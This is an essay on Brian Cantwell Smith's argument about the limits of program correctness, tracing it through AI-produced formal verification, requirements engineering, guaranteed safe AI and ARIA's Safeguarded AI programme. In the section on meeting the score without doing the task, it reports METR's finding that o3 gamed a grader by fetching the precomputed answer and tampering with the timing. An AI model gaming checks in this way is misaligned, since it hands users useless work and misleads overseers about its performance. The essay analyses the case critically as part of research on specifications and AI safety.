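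According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The result holds within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and covers test programs that do one thing at a time.

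OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that in this work Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library. This supports Smith's remark that trying to construct a proof is a good way to find bugs, and suggests he undervalued that benefit when he called a proof at best extra insurance.

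These are Ladkin's boring systems, on a scale he could hardly have expected in 1996. Almost everyone wants a program not to crash, whatever it is for, so a verifier can state that requirement without a model of the users or their purposes. But the guarantee is narrow. A library that answered every question wrongly could pass if it exited normally and failed no internal check, and so could a missile warning program that reported the moon as an attack.

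Some of the new proofs cover more of what a program is meant to do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard for its data format. Unlike SDI, zlib deals with subject matter close to mathematics and had an existing standard to meet.

Verification is still far from routine. In May, Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code cost too much for most production software. The October results may change that, but they came from a research project and cover chosen properties of existing libraries.

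### Where verified software failed

Two older studies tested Smith's argument by looking for bugs in software that people had already verified, which he could not have done in 1985. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If two versions differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

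One of the compilers was CompCert, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as one of the first major successes of large-scale verification. Yang and colleagues found faults in it, some of them in a part that nobody had verified. Two others arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler therefore produced instructions that the real processor could not represent, and its proof did not prevent this. In the verified middle of the compiler, however, the researchers did not find the kind of bug they had found in every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, they could not make the development version current at the time produce wrong code.

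In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified communication protocols.

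Both studies provide only limited evidence about verified software in general, and neither rules out remaining bugs in the verified parts. In both, proofs did remove faults from the code they covered, which is more than a reader might expect from Smith's proposal to call them proofs of relative consistency. Most of the remaining faults were at the boundaries of the verified code, in assumptions about what surrounded it, as Smith would have predicted.

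Engineers can move those edges outwards. The seL4 team assumed the C compiler was correct, but the October 2026 proofs are about compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot undermine them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that follows the machine code of a whole Linux program from start to finish on the much more common x86 processors. Smith's diagram puts one model between computer and world, which makes the gap look more fixed than it is, because later verifiers may prove what earlier ones assumed.

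Even so, the surroundings in all these cases were compilers, processors and operating systems, which people designed and documented. Barwise thought this part of the problem was manageable. None of this work tests whether anyone can model an enemy, a crisis or the contents of the sky well enough, so it gives little reason to trust the systems Smith was writing about.

### Unread proofs and unread specifications

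De Millo and colleagues have fared worse than Smith in some respects. They thought fully automatic verification was out of the question and predicted that, for any real program, the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". They also thought formal proofs of serious mathematics would be hopelessly long. When Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, revisited their paper in March 2025, Fermat's Last Theorem was the only famous theorem he listed as still lacking a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* supplied one in September 2026, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

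They were right that nobody would read such proofs. The proofs for the 123 libraries run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. Another program checks each step, so trust in the proof now depends on that checker and on whether the theorem was worth proving, rather than on colleagues patient enough to read it.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that this second kind of trust is now scarce. The proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the specification and the model of the machine do. Readers used to assume that researchers who spent years on a proof had chosen a meaningful property. Other experts also examined and built on CompCert and seL4, though both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those experts can examine. He wants people to stop calling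 software "formally verified" and instead name the program, the properties proved and the assumptions behind the proof.

Writing for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Smith's objection to the word "correct" has become ordinary advice among people who want more verification. Specifications now most need the social scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought proofs could never attract. Specifications are far shorter than the proofs, and people can still read them.

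## How has the essay influenced work on specification and AI safety?

Smith's essay has a small but traceable following among people who study software requirements. Few AI safety papers cite it. AI safety researchers have run into the same problem, the gap between a model and the world, but neither the most detailed proposal for proving AI systems safe nor a long critique of that proposal cites Smith. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, since anyone who tries to prove something about a physical system soon runs into this gap.

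### Requirements and the environment

After Barwise, the clearest case of a software researcher who took up the essay is Michael Jackson, a British software engineer. In the 1990s he and the American computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out a scheme for relating a program to the world, which they set out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It uses three kinds of statement:

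- The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running.
- The environment assumptions, W, describe the surroundings as they are, whether or not anybody builds the system.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do where it meets its surroundings.

The engineers' task is to show that R follows from W and S together:

W, S ⊢ R

Programmers can then prove separately that their program satisfies S. McCarthy's argument about safe landings had the same form, with his theory of the airport as W. Zave says the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. Patients, for example, care about what happens inside the machine only because it affects whether they get the right dose.

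Someone still has to state what the formal symbols refer to in the world. Zave and Jackson call such a statement a *designation*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. No proof can check a designation, so the scheme keeps an informal step but makes it visible.

Zave and Jackson don't discuss the 1960 false alarm at Thule, but it fits their scheme well:

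- R: the alarm sounds only when missiles are coming.
- W: only missiles return such echoes.
- S: the computers raise the alarm only when they receive such echoes.

R follows from W and S, and S held, but W was false because the moon also returned such echoes. Proofs that the program satisfied S and that W and S imply R would both have succeeded.

The scheme probably did not come from Smith. Zave traces it to ideas Jackson developed over many years of thinking about software, and mentions no debt to the essay. Jackson certainly knew the essay by July 2020. In *Correctness by Construction*, a message sent that month to a mailing list on system safety, Jackson (2020) credited Smith with explaining a fundamental difficulty, that the physical world is not a formal system and there is no theory of how to get from the informal to the formal.

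Jackson thought engineers needed a discipline rather than a theory. He was working on one that divides a system's behaviour into parts and gives each part its own model, covering only the properties of the world that part relies on. Another member of the list had said that modelling the surroundings was a simple idea, but that it was hard to make the model accurate and complete enough. Jackson agreed but insisted that the work was necessary. He wrote that without such a model, developers are programming a machine (the physical world) without an adequate definition of what their instructions do. In *From Worlds to Machines*, an account of Jackson's contributions, van Lamsweerde uses a car's handbrake controller as an example and discusses how engineers can question their assumptions as well as their requirements. These methods give people a shorter list of assumptions to check for each behaviour,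 though they could still overlook something like the moon.

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in engineered systems, went further in a February 2020 column for the *Communications of the ACM*. She wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", meaning that the software usually does what its designers asked for, but what they asked for was dangerous. She added that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, which is very close to Smith's "relative consistency". The historian of computing Edgar Daylight quotes both remarks in a 2020 blog post and says that Leveson was amplifying concerns Smith and Jackson had raised earlier. His comparison doesn't show that Leveson took the idea from Smith.

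Her claim about accidents is also harder to test than it sounds, because the number of requirements failures depends on what is considered part of the requirements. For example, the Thule false alarm was a requirements failure only if a false assumption about radar echoes counts as one.

By then many people held the idea. Leveson had criticised a National Academies report, and its editors replied in a letter to the *Communications of the ACM* that she had misdescribed it. They said the report supported the same arguments and cited earlier sources for them. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on how AI will affect software engineering, likewise says that a proof cannot show that a specification captures what the client intends. It suggests that engineers look to safety standards, where developers combine tests, proofs and human judgement to make their case.

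### Guaranteed safe AI

In AI safety, the proposal that comes closest to Smith's subject is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour and the world may change after the test. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, using three components:

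- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the system has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit.

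The safety specification is closer to what Zave and Jackson call a requirement (R) than to what they call a specification (S), because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that without a world model a verifier can check only how inputs relate to outputs, although people care about outcomes. They cite Leveson's work on safety engineering but not Smith.

Smith's objection applies to the world model. The guarantee holds relative to that model, as Dalrymple and colleagues say, so it is a kind of relative consistency. Their definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The designers of the Thule system would have failed to meet this requirement without knowing it.

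Dalrymple and colleagues expected this objection and have several replies. The simplest is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only about 37 per cent over 1,000. Stating these odds is more honest than offering an unqualified proof, but someone has to supply ε, which is an estimate of how well the model fits the world. The warning system at Thule also attached a number to its alarm, and that number was no more reliable than the assumptions behind it.

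Where designers can't predict what people will do, they can avoid some of this difficulty by using a conservative model, which specifies a set of possible behaviours and requires the verifier to check every one. If the designers at Thule had allowed for echoes from unknown objects, no verifier could have proved that an alarm meant missiles. They would have learned something useful from the failed proof before the system went live. However, a very cautious model may allow so many behaviours that no useful property can be proved.

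Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify safety. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that might. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form no person can inspect.

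Dalrymple and colleagues lastly reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Smith could accept both points. They also allow for some of the error he was concerned about, suggesting that the AI system be monitored for signs that its world model is wrong and replaced with a trustworthy backup if it is.

### Dickson's critique and the Safeguarded AI programme

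Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes essentially the same argument as Smith without citing him. Dickson first argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The engineers used a verification tool to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so verification could remove only that fifth.

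Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models that a strong guarantee would need. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed data about the body's initial state. A customer who received a proof about a DNA machine would still have to check whether the machine on the bench was the one the proof described.

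One reader replied under the post that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had suggested DNA machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require anyone to simulate a body. This correction is fair, and defenders can add that engineers may design new machines to be easy to verify. But the narrower guarantee brings back the original problem, because a machine that refuses every sequence on a list keeps people safe only if the list includes every dangerous sequence.

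Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but expected much less help with models and specifications, where he thought the hardest work lay. AI has since helped with proofs on a scale that few people expected in 2024. His view of specifications now looks too pessimistic for software, since Claude wrote formal specifications as well as proofs for the 123 libraries. Those results don't show whether AI can model an epidemic well enough to support a guarantee.

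Some people who like verification also thought its advocates had promised too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favoured a portfolio of methods and said that many papers substantially overclaimed.

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

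ARIA changed its plan because of rapid AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay a special team to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and verification. It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

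The programme's shift to cybersecurity moves it towards environments that people designed and documented, where verification has worked best. ARIA gave other reasons for the change, citing the urgency of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback in information technology. It still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, either before or after the programme ends in 2027.

The revised plan comes close to Smith in places. In *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that as proving gets easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully. She suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness for scientific models with uncertain causes. She also accepts Dickson's point that a proof is useful to outsiders only if they have good reason to believe it concerns the system in front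 of them. Her reading list includes Dalrymple and colleagues and the seL4 proof, but nothing by Smith.

Companies are pursuing the narrower goal of verified software. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several, including &Truth, which plans to prove AI-written programs correct. Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, is involved.

### Meeting the score without doing the task

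Smith's factoring program met its specification by returning 1 and 14, which was useless to the programmer. AI systems now do similar things in much more ingenious ways. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, described one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, and a scoring program checked the answer and timed the run. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

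In both cases the formal test left out something that everyone involved took for granted. The factoring program happened on the loophole while trying numbers in order, but o3's code searched for one outside the problem, which makes omissions more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rough specification may be good enough for a weak system but fail badly when a stronger one optimises for it.

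Dalrymple told ARIA that proofs are harder to game than tests, because an AI system has to prove its program correct for every case, not just those tested. He is right about tests, and a proof would have prevented o3's trick if the specification had ruled out borrowing the answer. But a system can still exploit a gap in the specification. In Smith's example, a program that always returns 1 and C can be proved correct for every number C, because 1 × C = C.

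*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the weakness in training AI systems to follow human values comes from fixing a specification in advance. It does not claim that specifications are useless or that values can't be formalised. This argument resembles Smith's view that a model is safest where people can find its faults and revise it.

### Reckoning and judgment

Smith returned to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished *reckoning*, the calculation at which computers excel, from *judgment*, which he described as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system with judgment would have to care about the difference between right and wrong, and between how things appear and how they are.

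The book extends the essay's concern with models to modern AI systems that learn from data. In 1985 Smith was writing about programs whose designers had written down their model of the world. Nobody has to do that for a system that learns from data, but Smith thought the deeper problem remained, because the data already reflects the way people divide the world into objects. He regarded that division as one of the main achievements of intelligence. He most feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgment, and would come to expect no more than reckoning from one another.

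Smith died in September 2025. His last book, *Computational Reflections* (2026), is more about the foundations of computing than about AI. According to the foreword by Henry Thompson, an old friend, it grew out of an assumption that took up one section of a chapter in Smith's proposed doctoral thesis. Thompson says Smith argues in the book that computer science is stuck because the whole field has missed a problem.

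Friends and colleagues discussed Smith's work at a symposium in Toronto in February 2026. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that Güven Güzeldere, a researcher on AI and consciousness, said large language models confirm Smith's critique. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell agreed. In her talk, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she quoted Smith's statement that no approach to AI had even begun to address what developing judgment would involve, and said this was still true. She granted that AI systems win gold medals in mathematics competitions and write complex code, but counted these as reckoning rather than judgment. In her view, these systems have no self for which anything is at stake and cannot reliably handle situations outside their training.

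The o3 case is the best support for the distinction. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no. It could evidently describe the user's intention, so it is not clear that better reckoning about that intention would have helped. o3 seems to have lacked any commitment to acting on it. But people also cheat knowingly, and that doesn't show that they are incapable of judgment.

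The strongest objection is that the distinction between reckoning and judgment doesn't predict what AI systems will be unable to do. Smith wrote in 2019 that neither deep learning nor any proposed successor would lead to genuine intelligence. Since then, as Ammann reports, an AI model has rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer between two and 17 weeks. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a larger feat. If every such success counts as reckoning once it has happened, no performance could count against Smith's view. Mitchell's claim that nobody has begun to work on judgment is also too strong, because developers now train AI models on human feedback and written principles about how to behave, though they may be doing it badly.

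Smith's essay offers reliability as a more practical standard. An AI system could build a good record where people can tolerate its early mistakes, whether or not anything matters to it.
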